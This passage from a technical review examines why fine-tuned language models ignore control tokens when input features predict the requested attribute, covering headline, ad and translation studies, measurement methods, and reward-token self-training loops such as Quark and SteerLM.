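When prompts kept the usual syntactic pattern, the model did as well with antonyms that reversed the meaning as with synonyms that preserved it. Shaib and colleagues conclude that syntax can override meaning. The effect has limits, since random words in the same pattern ruined the answers.

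The lower scores with borrowed patterns may also partly reflect the model following the sentence pattern rather than the subject. Because the wording was neutral, the pattern was the main sign of which type of fact the prompt requested, which made it something like a control token. A borrowed pattern therefore requested a type of fact that didn't match the subject. On this interpretation, the experiment is a second case of a model following the marker when the two cues conflict.

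Shaib and colleagues found a similar drop in a model they had not trained on artificial data. On a sentiment task that was part of OLMo-2-7B's instruction tuning, accuracy with synonyms was 0.85 for familiar patterns and 0.48 for others. They call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they could not confirm that those models were trained on the same data.

### Whether the training method matters

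All the fine-tuning described so far is supervised, meaning the model learns to reproduce a given answer. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compares supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with two methods that learn from preferences. DPO trains on pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer, and KTO trains on answers marked individually as good or bad. The researchers built nine datasets, each with a misleading pattern in either 10% or 90% of the examples, and trained 162 Llama models in three sizes.

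The results went in several directions. The table gives average accuracy at 10% and then at 90%, for four of the nine datasets.

| Misleading pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on a document: the right response is always "no answer" | 0.465 → 0.108 | 0.309 → 0.284 | 0.307 → 0.200 |
| Questions on a document: the answer is always in the last 70% of the text | 0.439 → 0.320 | 0.305 → 0.301 | 0.302 → 0.290 |
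| Arithmetic: the result is always between 1 and 5 | 0.538 → 0.643 | 0.787 → 0.779 | 0.800 → 0.751 |
| Arithmetic: correct solutions contain certain common words | 0.551 → 0.567 | 0.775 → 0.781 | 0.802 → 0.807 |

SFT's accuracy fell the most on the document questions, but it was still the most accurate method in the second row, at 90%. Its accuracy rose on arithmetic. Two other datasets, which test instruction following, provide little evidence because most of the models scored close to zero at both levels.

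The comparison is of limited use for control tokens because most of the patterns were in the answers, such as an irrelevant date in every correct one, so they didn't set one part of the input against another. The second row comes closest to doing that, because the position of the answer is a property of the document. In that row, DPO and KTO barely changed while SFT lost 12 points. This is a reason to test preference training on control tokens, but not yet to adopt it.

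### Reading a token and acting on it

Models relied on tokens and sentence patterns over content in the experiments that compared them most directly, so the weakness of the length token still needs an explanation. The headline model probably recognises its token easily but has more trouble acting on it. In the study by Mateos Salles and colleagues, the model only had to output one label, so recognising the token was enough to choose it. They chose classification partly because correlations are harder to isolate when the output can be any text, and they leave open how such tokens affect generation.

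The token has to change which details a headline model leaves out, which phrasing it uses and when it stops. The model also has to read the article whatever the token is, because the article supplies the content. In learning to write suitable content, the model may also learn the usual length without having to learn it separately. The token then has to change a headline whose form already fits.

The headline model's errors are consistent with this. It sometimes missed the requested length even on matched requests, so part of its difficulty was producing that length at all.

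Politeness should be easier on this account, because it often depends on a pronoun and a verb ending. Sennrich and colleagues' politeness tokens did work well. But many of their training sentences contained no other cue to the right form of address, so the comparison can't show whether the tokens worked because politeness is easy to produce or because the model had few other cues to use. No experiment described here varied these two factors independently.

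## How the failure is detected and how large it is

A developer can look for the failure in the training data, in the model's outputs, or in the statistical link between input and output. Chai and colleagues checked the data and the outputs for three kinds of text, and Gu and colleagues measured the statistical link for translation. Both studies used small models that are now old, so their figures describe the failure as it stood in 2022 and 2019.

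### The three datasets

The PENS headline data include two test sets. The random set pairs each article with its published headline. For the other set, 103 college students wrote short or long headlines without seeing the published one, about 3.7 per article. This set contains 5,509 headlines of each length and, unlike the training data, includes both a short and a long headline for the same article.

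The meta-reviews come from MReD, a collection covering four years of the machine-learning conference ICLR. Annotators sorted every sentence into one of nine categories, such as "strength", "weakness" or "decision". The model receives the reviews, the reviewers' ratings, the meta-review so far and a token for the category of the next sentence, then writes that sentence. The training set is small and uneven, with 1,491 "weakness" sentences but only 24 in which the senior reviewer disagrees with the others. In the test set, most categories have 200 sentences.

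The advertising data are much larger, with about 6.6 million training ads and the web pages they link to. Each of the nine tokens names a selling strategy. A page has ads using 1.9 of these strategies on average, so many pages already appear with more than one token.

### Predicting the attribute from the input

Developers can check the data for a shortcut by training a classifier to predict the attribute from the input alone, then testing it on unseen inputs. The baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the most common attribute. Chai and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base as their classifier and reached 73% on headline length. The same method reached 33% for meta-reviews, where the baseline was 13%, and 36% for ads, where it was 23%.

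The same kind of classifier scored 80%, 60% and 45% on the data it had trained on, so a developer who tested only on that data would overestimate the shortcut. The drop on unseen inputs is hard to interpret for meta-reviews, though, because the test set also has a more even mix of categories than the training set.

Chai and colleagues couldn't tell directly which cues a fine-tuned RoBERTa uses, so they trained a simpler classifier on word counts and looked at the words with the largest weights. Besides "usa today" and "petfinder", they found "cbsnewyork", which predicted a long headline, and "cartoonist's homepage" and "saildrone" (a weather service), which predicted a short one. Longer articles also tended to have longer headlines, but the correlation was only 0.1, so article length accounts for about 1% of the variation in headline length.

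In the meta-reviews, sentence order is one cue, since "abstract" often leads to "strength" and then to "weakness". The ratings are another, because a highly rated paper gets more sentences about its strengths. For ads, the cue is the industry. Usually, travel companies advertise a location, car sellers urge the customer to act, and shops mention promotions or shipping.

These last correlations arise because advertisers choose what tends to work for their page. But a choice that works on average can be wrong for a particular search. In an example from Chai and colleagues, "Buy Truck Engines Now" suits somebody searching for "truck engine", while "New & Used Truck Engines" suits somebody searching for "used truck engine". A system that writes one ad of every kind in advance can pick the better one for each search, but only if the model follows its control tokens.

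A good score from the classifier proves that the shortcut exists, but not that the generating model uses it. A shortcut may also exist when the score is poor, because the attribute may still be almost certain for a small group of inputs. The classifier's probabilities for individual inputs are more useful for finding such groups, and inverse-propensity resampling, one of the remedies, also uses them.

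### Generating under every token

The direct test is to run the trained model on every test input once with each possible token, detect the attribute of each output, and compute control accuracy separately for matched and mismatched requests. Chai and colleagues fine-tuned BART-base, a small pretrained model that generates one text from another.

| | Headlines | Meta-reviews | Ads |
|---|---|---|---|
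| Number of tokens | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Attribute predicted from the input alone | 73% | 33% | 36% |
| Always guessing the most common attribute | 64% | 13% | 23% |
| Control accuracy, matched requests | 89.6% | 90% | 76% |
| Control accuracy, mismatched requests | 64.1% | 75% | 65% |
| Difference in points | 25.5 | 15 | 11 |

The headline model has the largest gap, even though the classifier's gain over the majority guess was smallest there, at 9 points. Three datasets that differ in size, task and number of tokens can't establish a rule, but they give developers reason not to estimate the size of the failure from the classifier's score.

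Like the headline model, the meta-review and ad models used their tokens. If a model ignored them, its accuracies across the nine tokens would add up to 100%. They add up to about 690% (90 + 8 × 75) for the meta-review model and about 596% for the ad model.

Overall control accuracy can mislead in either direction. With nine tokens, eight in nine requests are mismatched, so the overall figure for meta-reviews (76.5%) is close to the figure for mismatched requests. With two tokens, the overall figure is roughly the average of a good result on matched requests and a bad one on mismatched requests. The headline model scored 78.0% overall on the students' articles, and readers can't tell from that figure how differently it treats the two kinds of request.

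The headline gap also needs a correction because about 64% of the test headlines are long, so about 64% of matched requests are for "long", compared with 36% of mismatched ones. A model that favoured long headlines would therefore do better on matched requests even without using any shortcut in the article.

It is possible to put a ceiling on this effect. Let L be the share of "long" requests the model satisfies and S the share of "short" ones, and suppose that the article makes no difference to either. Then

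$$\text{matched} = 0.64L + 0.36S, \qquad \text{mismatched} = 0.36L + 0.64S,$$

and the gap is 0.28(L − S). Adding the two measured accuracies gives L + S = 1.537. Since L can't exceed 1, the difference L − S is at most 0.463, and the gap is at most 13 points. A general preference for long headlines could thus produce about half of the observed 25.5 points. The rest has to depend on the article. Reporting each token separately would show the actual split. The meta-reviews have much less of this problem, because their test set contains similar numbers of most categories.

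The measurement also depends on the detector's accuracy. Counting characters is exact, but the classifier that detects categories in meta-reviews has a macro-F1 of 79%, and the one for ads is weaker. The ad classifier also labelled the training set, so an ad model that reproduces the classifier's mistakes is scored as correct.

The classifier put 68.1% of the generated ads in the requested category, while professional judges who sorted the ads into the nine categories by hand put 52.1% there. That 16-point difference is larger than the 11-point difference between matched and mismatched ads. The judges may have drawn the lines between categories differently, so their figure isn't automatically the right one, but the ad results deserve less trust than the headline results.

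Some mismatched requests are also hard to fulfill. For one meta-review, the reviewers liked the paper, and the model wrote about a strength when asked for a weakness. The model seems to have used the shortcut, but the reviews also contained less about weaknesses for it to draw on.

### Measuring how far the output follows the input

The generation test requires a reference output for every input to decide which requests are matched, but a test based on mutual information does not. The developer chooses a property of the input that might serve as a shortcut, such as the outlet an article comes from, and requests every token equally often for each value of that property. A detector then records the attribute of each output. If the outputs follow the tokens, their attributes should be independent of the chosen property.

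Gu and colleagues applied this to translation, where the token is a tag for the target language. They write i for the language of the source sentence, j for the language the tag requests, and z for the language that actually comes out, which a language-identification program detects. For K + 1 languages, their estimate is

$$I(i;z) \approx \frac{1}{(K+1)^2}\sum_{i,j}\log\frac{\tilde p(z,i)}{\tilde p(z)\,\tilde p(i)},$$

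where p̃ is the observed frequency. The fraction exceeds 1 when a source language and an output language occur together more often than chance would produce.

Suppose there are four languages, and each is requested equally often for every source language. If a model always obeys the tag, the mutual information is 0 bits between source and output language and 2 bits between tag and output language. If it obeys the tag for English sentences but translates everything else into English, the first value rises to 0.49 bits and the second falls to 0.38 bits.

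A model can score 0 bits for I(i;z) and still ignore its control token. This happens if it answers every request in English or writes only long headlines, because an output that never varies can't depend on anything. The developer therefore also needs I(j;z), the link between token and output.

### Why the translation model answers in English

If the model has seen Spanish paired only with English, a Spanish sentence predicts English output as reliably as the tag does. Gu and colleagues separate a translation into its language and its meaning. Ideally, the tag controls the language and the source sentence controls the meaning, but in ordinary training the source sentence influences both. If its influence on the language grows at the expense of the tag's, the model responds in English when asked for French.

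The run in which I(i;z) rose as quality fell in the missing directions used four times the default batch size. The proposed explanation is that conditions that make translation easier to learn also make the false link easier to learn. For example, when the model had to translate a Russian sentence into Chinese, its output was in Chinese early in such a run, later included English words, and eventually was entirely in English.

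The curves alone are weak evidence of a cause, since many quantities drift over a training run. The remedies are a better test because they change the correlation.

Ordinary validation misses the failure, so Gu and colleagues also had the model translate in each direction for which it had no training pairs. They then used a separate language model to score how plausible the output was as text in the target language. English text, for example, scores badly when the target is Chinese. They added this score to the usual one when choosing which version of the model to keep, and needed no reference translations for those directions.

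### Decoder pre-training and back-translation

In decoder pre-training, one of the two remedies, Gu and colleagues replaced the representation of the source sentence with zeros for the first 20,000 steps. The decoder, which writes the output, could then use only the tag and the words already written, so only the tag indicated which language to start in. They then trained the model normally on the same data. The remedy requires little extra computation and no extra text.

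Back-translation fills the gaps in the data. To create a Spanish-French pair, a model can translate the English half of an existing English-French pair into Spanish. Alternatively, the multilingual model can translate the French half directly into Spanish, a direction it never trained on. Gu and colleagues used a version with decoder pre-training for this direct translation. Either way, the input is machine-translated Spanish and the output is human-written French. They did this for every missing direction and retrained from scratch. Every source language now occurred with every output language, so I(i;z) was close to zero in the training data from the beginning. The drawback is that the number of directions grows with the square of the number of languages.

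The largest gains came on MultiUN, a collection of United Nations documents. The training set paired Arabic, Chinese and Russian only with English, with 2 million sentence pairs for each language. The table gives average BLEU scores for MultiUN and, for comparison, the European Parliament data.

| Training | MultiUN, missing directions | MultiUN, trained directions | European Parliament, missing directions |
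|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.0 | 44.5 | 29.4 |
| Decoder pre-training | 30.6 | 45.8 | 32.6 |
| Back-translation through English | 36.2 | 45.7 | 33.1 |
| Back-translation by the multilingual model | 37.1 | 47.4 | 33.4 |
| Real pairs for every direction | 36.8 | 45.6 | 34.4 |

On MultiUN, back-translation did as well as real pairs in every direction. It also nearly matched the usual workaround of translating through English with two separate models, which scored 37.6. Decoder pre-training provides stronger evidence for the diagnosis because it doubled the score with the same translation data. The model could evidently learn a good deal about translating Russian into Chinese from pairs with English, but ordinary training had left that ability unused.

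However, BLEU depends on both whether the output is in the right language and how good the translation is. *Rethinking Zero-shot Neural Machine Translation* also reports how often the output was in the requested language, which is the better measure for a study of control tokens. On MultiUN, an ordinary model managed this 57.5% of the time, a model with decoder pre-training 91.9%, and a model that also learned to restore corrupted English sentences 95.8%. On the European Parliament data, the ordinary model was already at 98.2%. The restoration task still raised BLEU there from 24.4 to 29.5, so most of that gain must have come from better translation.

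### Changing the tag, the data and the starting point

Later work on translation calls this failure "off-target" translation. *Language Tags Matter for Zero-Shot Neural Machine Translation* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) varied only the tags. It compared putting the target-language tag before the source sentence with putting it at the start of the output, each with and without a second tag naming the source language.

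In a small dataset of talks, 9.2% of translations in language directions missing from training came out in the wrong language when only the target-language tag preceded the source text. Adding a source-language tag raised this to 94.1%. On the European Parliament data, the same change raised the rate from 1.2% to 79.5%. BLEU scores in the trained directions barely differed, at 32.3 and 32.6 on the talks.

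This fits the account of available cues in the experiments on shortcuts. The source tag adds nothing the model couldn't work out from the sentence, but it makes the misleading cue available in a single word. The tag's position also had its own effect. On a larger set of talks in 20 languages, moving a lone target tag from the input to the start of the output raised the error rate from 12.6% to 58.5%. Wu and colleagues found that, for one Russian sentence, the model kept attending to the tag when it came before the source, but attended to it less after the first few words when it was in the output. One sentence is weak evidence that attention explains the difference, but the error rates come from full test sets.

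Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) give the best evidence that the pattern in the data causes the error, in *On the Shortcut Learning in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*. They built six datasets of equal size, each with a different central language, such as English or German, that was the source or target of every translation pair. The language of the wrong outputs changed with the central language, which a general bias towards English would not explain. With English at the centre, 36.2% of translations in directions missing from the training data were in the wrong language, and 35.8% were in English. With Chinese at the centre, only 4.3% were in the wrong language, and 4.1% were in Chinese.

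When Wang and colleagues started from mBART50, a model pretrained on many languages, the wrong-language rate around English rose from 36.2% to 94.8%, although the trained directions improved slightly. Given French sentences and a German tag, the model without pretraining produced German 60% of the time and English otherwise. The pretrained model produced English every time, regardless of the tag.

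This result differs from that of Gu and colleagues, whose pretraining helped, because the two kinds of pretraining have opposite effects on how much the model relies on the tag. Gu and colleagues blanked out the source, so the decoder had to rely on the tag. mBART50 was pretrained to restore damaged sentences in the same language, so French input always produces French output and the tag is redundant. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning only has to replace the rule "copy the source language" with "write English", and neither rule uses the tag. The pretraining data probably matters too, because *Rethinking Zero-shot Neural Machine Translation* found that pretraining on sentence restoration helped on the European Parliament data.

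In their sample outputs, after 300 to 500 steps of fine-tuning, the pretrained model translated a French sentence about the northern lights into Chinese, as requested, and the Chinese was fluent though inaccurate. At 600 steps it produced only a string of tags. From 700 steps on it wrote English, and it was still doing so at 100,000. At least for this sentence, the model could follow the tag early in fine-tuning but lost that ability with more training.

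Wang and colleagues used this tendency to forget as a remedy. For the last 10,000 of 100,000 training steps, they removed all pairs that translate into the central language. Averaged over the six datasets, the wrong-language rate fell from 13.9% to 1.2% without pretraining and from 59.3% to 2.3% with it, while the trained directions lost half a BLEU point. With the pretrained model, they had to remove those pairs completely, because keeping even 0.1% of them undid most of the benefit.

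The same remedy left more errors on a noisier dataset of 50 languages, 11.4% without pretraining and 13.4% with it. That dataset comes from a larger collection in which 5.8% of examples have a "translation" that is still in the source language. The target-language tag on those examples is wrong, so bad labels may cause some of the remaining errors, and changing the training schedule would not fix those.

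Other researchers explain the failure differently. *Unlikelihood Tuning on Negative Samples Amazingly Improves Zero-Shot Translation* (2023), which found wrong-language rates as high as 99.5%, argues that the tag can steer the model in any translation direction until the output contains words in the wrong language. In training, the preceding words are always in the right language, so the model never learns to recover. *On the Off-Target Problem of Zero-Shot Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2023) attributes the problem to the vocabulary that languages share, and reports that giving the decoder separate vocabularies reduces it. Both explanations are compatible with the shortcut. The correlation could cause the model to write the first word in English, and the words already written could then keep the rest of the sentence in English.

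### What exists for newer language models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the headline test on a language model from 2025 or 2026. The gaps may be smaller in these models. Chai and colleagues cite evidence that large pretrained models learn efficiently from a few examples that break a correlation. But smaller gaps are still only a prediction, and mBART50 shows that pretraining can also strengthen a shortcut.

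Translation has been studied more, although the request there is now usually a sentence such as "Translate this from German to Korean" rather than a tag. The closest parallel to the work of Gu and colleagues is *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Translate* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024). It shows that 32 sentence pairs can be enough to make a language model translate well, and that training on one direction carries over to others. But when English was the only output language in training, the model could misread the task and translate worse into other languages, presumably because it had learned to write English instead of to translate.

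Stap and Monz (2025), in *The Effect of Language Diversity When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Translation*, provide the best recent numbers. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Tower, a family of translation models built on Llama 2, on different sets of translation directions among twelve languages. The table shows how often the output was in the wrong language. The "six fine-tuned languages" are those in the 30-direction set.

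| Fine-tuning | One of the six fine-tuned languages and one other | Two other languages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 65% |
| 30 directions among six languages | 13% | 31% |
| All 132 directions | 0% | 0% |

Every version wrote in the right language when translating between the six languages. The 30-direction model also made far fewer errors on pairs of unfamiliar languages than a model fine-tuned only on the ten directions to and from English. The shortcut account predicts this, since any sentence that isn't English gets an English translation in the ten-direction set. But the larger set also had about three times as many examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the correlation. Weight decay and LoRA, which limit how much fine-tuning can change a model, brought no comparable improvement. A 13-billion-parameter version showed the same trends.

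The 44% and 65% come from a model that had not been fine-tuned for the task, so they aren't failure rates of fine-tuning. Stap and Monz also don't measure mutual information. The model may have made some of the errors because it didn't know the language well enough. Icelandic, one of the six other languages, may have been absent from Llama 2's training data, and *How Multilingual Are Large Language Models Fine-Tuned for Translation?* (2024) singles it out as a case where Tower models often answer in the wrong language.

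Fine-tuning can damage control in other ways. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026) reports that general methods against forgetting don't preserve a model's ability to follow instructions specific to translation. A developer who sees a fine-tuned model disregard a request for polite German would have to rule out that kind of loss before blaming a correlation in the data. The developer can first run the same requests on the model from before fine-tuning, then compare matched with mismatched requests, since general forgetting would be expected to affect the matched ones too.

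## What changes when a model writes its own training pairs

In the headline, advertising and translation data, the link between input and attribute came from how people wrote or collected the texts. A developer who trains a model on its own outputs also has to choose how to score them and how to turn the scores into control tokens. Those choices can create a new link between input and token, or produce tokens that don't reflect any real difference between outputs.

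### The loop

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, used such a loop to make GPT-2 less toxic. It has four steps:

1. The model writes a continuation for each of 85,000 prompts, and a classifier scores each one from 0 (toxic) to 1 (harmless).
2. The developer sorts all the continuations by score and cuts the list into five equal groups. Each group has its own reward token, from r₁ for the worst to r₅ for the best.
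3. The developer fine-tunes the model to reproduce each continuation from its prompt and its reward token.
4. The model writes new continuations, this time with r₅ before every prompt. These join the pool, and the loop returns to step 2.

For a pair (x, y) in group k, step 3 maximises

$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x, r_k) - \beta \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x, r_k)\big).$$

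The first term is the usual training objective. The second is a penalty, with strength β, that keeps the model's next-word probabilities close to those of the original model p₀.

The model generates every new continuation with the token r₅, but each continuation is then relabeled with the token that matches its score. Self-training without a filter skips this relabeling, so a long headline written for the request "short" would keep the label "short".

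The loop worked well for its purpose of reducing toxic text. GPT-2 wrote at least one toxic text in 25 attempts for 52.0% of the test prompts. The trained model, given r₅, did so for 3.5%, and a model trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, did so for 4.4%.

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, applied the idea to chat assistants, with several attributes at once. They trained a model to predict scores from 0 to 9 for qualities such as helpfulness and humor, using 48,800 conversations that people had rated. They used this model to label another 348,600 conversations, then fine-tuned a second model to write each response from the prompt and a string of scores such as "quality:6, humor:9". Finally, they sampled responses with quality set to 9, scored them, and fine-tuned again on the new scores. *SteerLM* is only partly a case of self-generated training, because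 most of its data came from existing collections, as *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) points out.

The largest SteerLM model scored 104.2% of ChatGPT-3.5's total when GPT-4 judged responses to 80 prompts. But Dong and colleagues set quality and helpfulness to 9 and every other attribute to 0 for every prompt, so the test can't show whether the model responds to changes in these settings. *HelpSteer2* (2024) notes that the original method does not explicitly enforce the requested scores. Its revised version samples several responses per prompt and trains the model towards those that fit the requested scores.

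Reward tokens are still in use. *RC-GRPO* (2026) trains tool-using agents with one token for high reward and one for low. *Introspective X Training* (2026) puts either a written critique or one of five quality labels, from "low" to "high", before each training text. Castillo and colleagues use a SteerLM-style attribute list as one of their baselines.

### When the score depends on the prompt

Suppose half of the prompts are easy and their outputs score between 0.8 and 0.9, while outputs for the hard half score between 0.2 and 0.3. The developer sorts all the outputs together and labels the top half "high" and the bottom half "low". Every output for an easy prompt is then labeled "high", and every output for a hard prompt "low". The label has an entropy of 1 bit, but H(A|X) is zero because the prompt alone determines the label. The model can therefore ignore the token without increasing its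 training loss. A user who requests a "high" answer to a hard prompt is asking for a combination that never appeared in the training data.

Ranking each output only against others for the same prompt restores the full bit of information that the label adds to the prompt. Half of the outputs for every prompt are then labeled "high", so the prompt no longer predicts the label.

*Quark* makes the global cut. In real data the score ranges usually overlap, so the damage is partial. To estimate the damage, suppose each score is the sum of a prompt effect and an output effect, both normally distributed, and the developer cuts at the median of all the scores.

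| Share of the variance in scores due to the prompt | H(A\|X) after a global cut |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit |
| 50% | 0.72 bits |
| 90% | 0.33 bits |
| 99% | 0.10 bits |

Ranking within each prompt would give the token 1 bit of information in every row. Under the global cut, most of the remaining information comes from prompts of medium difficulty, whose outputs fall on both sides of the cut. The token adds little for very easy or very hard prompts.

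Reinforcement learning often deals with such differences by subtracting a baseline, which is the score the model can expect on that prompt. Lu and colleagues write that they quantize scores instead of subtracting a baseline. Sorting scores into groups limits the effect of extreme values, but it leaves the differences between prompts in place. GRPO, a widely used method, does remove them. As *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026) describes it, GRPO samples a group of responses to the same input and replaces each reward Rᵢ with

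$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in that group. A developer could use these adjusted scores to assign the tokens.

Ranking within prompts has two drawbacks. It needs several outputs per prompt, whereas each round of *Quark* adds only one. It also makes the token's meaning depend on the prompt, so an answer that scores 0.28 can be "high" on a hard prompt while one that scores 0.82 is "low" on an easy prompt. That is acceptable for quality, since a user who asks for "high" wants the best answer the model can give to that prompt. It is a problem for headline length, because the shortest of five candidates may still have 62 characters and not fit on the phone.

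Lu and colleagues' main ablations vary the number of groups, the token used for sampling and the penalty, but not whether the cut is global. Their sentiment experiment comes closest to testing mismatched requests. When they trained for positive sentiment, 95.0% of continuations were positive after neutral prompts, but only 46.6% were after prompts that GPT-2 had always continued negatively. Most of this gap is probably due to the difficulty of turning a negative text positive, because PPO, which uses no reward token, had almost the same gap (94.1% and 43.1%). The global cut might also have contributed.

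### When the outputs hardly differ

Ranking within a prompt always produces a top half and a bottom half, even if the outputs are nearly identical. In the extreme case, the model writes the same headline eight times and the developer breaks the ties at random. H(C|X) is then 1 bit, but so is H(C|X,Y), because the headline doesn't reveal which token it received. The token therefore adds no information about the output, and a developer who checks only whether the prompt predicts the label would miss this.

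*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) gives an example in which the options differ only slightly. A player chooses between two slot machines that pay out 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and at first picks each equally often. If the player then imitates only the successful plays, they choose the better machine 50.5% of the time. Their success rate rises from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible gain. By the measure used for headlines, a token for "success" carries about 0.00007 bits about which machine the player chose.

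Imitating successes gives the same result as an ideal model that has learned from both successes and failures and then receives the "success" token. Russo proves that three quantities are equal at each step of such a process: the relative improvement in the success rate from changing that one choice, the size of the change in behaviour (measured by the χ² divergence), and what he calls action-influence. Action-influence is

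$$\left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of the success rate across actions}}{\text{mean success rate}}\right)^2,$$

with both taken over the actions that the original model would choose. For the slot machines it is (0.005/0.5)² = 0.0001. If the available choices barely affect success, the token barely changes the output, however much data the developer collects.

The labelling rule can enlarge a small difference. On the hard prompts, for example, output scores are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.3, with an average of 0.250. If the developer marks each output as a success with a probability equal to its score, the successes average 0.253. If the developer instead marks the top half of each prompt's outputs as "high", those average 0.275. Ranking makes the token more informative, provided that the scores reflect real differences.

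Later rounds of the loop can reduce the differences further, because the model samples only under the best token. Lu and colleagues kept all five groups in training partly for this reason. Training on the best group alone lowered toxicity more than training on all five, but the share of distinct word pairs, a measure of diversity, fell from 0.79 to 0.43. It also left every example with the same token, so the token carried no information.

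Developers can also add variety when they sample. For an experiment on repetitive text, Lu and colleagues generated half of the outputs by always choosing the most probable next word, which tends to cause repetition, and the other half by random sampling. Dong and colleagues combined the top quality score with many values for the other attributes. *RC-GRPO* adds failed attempts from exploration runs to the successful ones, so that both tokens have examples.

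### What else the selected outputs have in common

When a developer selects outputs for one property, fine-tuning also teaches the model the other properties those outputs share. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in an attempt to shorten a model's reasoning. On 60% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the 14-billion-parameter version of Hermes 4 ran out of space before it finished reasoning.

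They collected 10,709 of the model's own long reasoning traces, cut each at 20,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), added the marker that ends the reasoning, and had the model write an answer. They then fine-tuned the model on these examples and some of its original training data. In a control run, they replaced the cut traces with the same number of random examples from the original data. The table shows how often each model failed to finish its reasoning. AIME is a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

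| Test | Before | Control run | Trained on whole cut traces | Trained on the closing marker only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 28.2% | 15.1% | 34.0% | 0.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 25.9% | 17.6% | 34.9% | 0.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 18.2% | 30.0% | 49.6% | 0.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | 60.0% | 24.2% | 39.7% | 0.5% |

Training the model to stop at 20,000 tokens made it overrun more often on three of the four tests. On GPQA Diamond, the overrun rate rose from 18.2% to 49.6%. Part of that rise has another cause, since the control run also reached 30.0%. Compared with the control, training on the cut traces raised the rate by 15 to 20 points on all four tests, including LiveCodeBench, where the rate was lower than the starting model's.

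Teknium and colleagues suspect that certain phrases, such as a repeated "Alternatively", lead to longer reasoning. They had selected long traces, so training on them would teach the model to write such phrases more often. They saw loops and "word salad" in the data but didn't measure how common these were. They say they don't completely understand the mechanism.

The remedy, loss masking, kept the same mix of data but left the reasoning and answer in the cut examples out of the loss. The model still read that text, but in those examples it learned only from the closing marker and the end-of-output marker. The failure rate fell to 0.6% or less, but accuracy on AIME 2024 also fell, from 55.0% to 35.4%. When the limit was raised from 20,000 tokens to 30,000, accuracy recovered to 55.4% and the failure rate stayed at 0.1%.

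The experiment used no control token, and every cut trace had the same limit, unlike in methods that draw length budgets at random. But the same problem could occur with reward tokens. The developers wanted to teach one decision in a text of 20,000 tokens, and training on the other tokens taught the habits of a model that runs long. Loss masking worked because that decision was in one place. With a reward token, the model has to learn the whole output, so the developer can't mask everything but the useful part.

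*RC-GRPO* may have a confound, because its successful examples come from the benchmark's reference solutions and its failures come from the model's own exploration runs. The high-reward token may therefore come to mean "in the style of the reference solutions" as well as "successful". Drawing successes and failures from the same source would separate the two meanings.

### When a high score was luck

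Sometimes an output gets a high score by chance. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows how this affects agents that choose actions based on a desired return, the total reward they are asked to obtain. The desired return works like a reward token.

In their gambling example, the training data contain three actions in equal numbers. One always pays 1. The other two are gambles, and one of these pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. Among the episodes that paid 1, two-thirds used the safe action and one-third used this gamble. An agent trained on the data and asked for a return of 1 reproduces those proportions, and its average return is

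$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times(-2.5) \approx -0.17.$$

More data would not help, because the successful episodes leave out the times when the same gamble lost. The gamble therefore looks as good as the safe action.

ESPER, a method from Paster and colleagues, groups episodes so that an episode's group indicates how the agent behaved but doesn't help predict chance events. It then labels each episode with its group's average return instead of its own. Episodes in which the agent gambles are therefore labelled −2.5, even when the gamble wins. The best average return on the gambling task rose from −0.02 to the maximum of 1.0, and the score on the puzzle game 2048 rose from 0.57 to 0.81.

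Luck of this kind matters less when a language model writes a single reply because, as Russo points out, each word it chooses is added to the text with no chance event in between. Chance can still enter through an unreliable scorer, a user's replies, or a tool's results. If random error makes up half of the variance in scores for a prompt, the top-scoring half of the outputs will exceed the average true quality by only about 71% as much as they would with exact scores. Averaging four independent ratings of each output, a simple version of the ESPER remedy, raises that to about 89%.

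Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, set out the conditions under which an agent obtains the return it is asked for. The requested return must occur in the data with probability at least α from every starting point. At each step, the next state and the reward must be predictable except with probability at most ε. The request must also fall by the amount of reward already received. With unlimited data, the average shortfall over H steps is then at most

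$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2.$$

For a single reply with an exact scorer, ε is zero, and so is the shortfall. The coverage condition, α > 0, must still hold. It is the overlap condition for reward tokens, and the global cut violates it because no output for a hard prompt is "high". With limited data, low coverage is also a problem, as it is for rare headline lengths, because another of the paper's bounds grows in proportion to 1/α.

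One of their counterexamples has the same arithmetic as the headlines with unreliable tags. Suppose a good action succeeds 99% of the time but makes up only 1% of the data, while a bad action succeeds 1% of the time and makes up the other 99%. Half of all successes then come from the bad action, so an agent asked for success chooses the bad action half the time. It succeeds in 50% of attempts, when always choosing the good action would succeed in 99%.

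Russo replies to these results by comparing the agent with the behaviour it learned from, rather than with the best policy. The agent in that counterexample falls far short of the best policy, but the behaviour it learned from succeeded only about 2% of the time. Russo proves that exact conditioning on success never lowers the success rate. When it fails, it leaves the behaviour almost unchanged, as with the slot machines.

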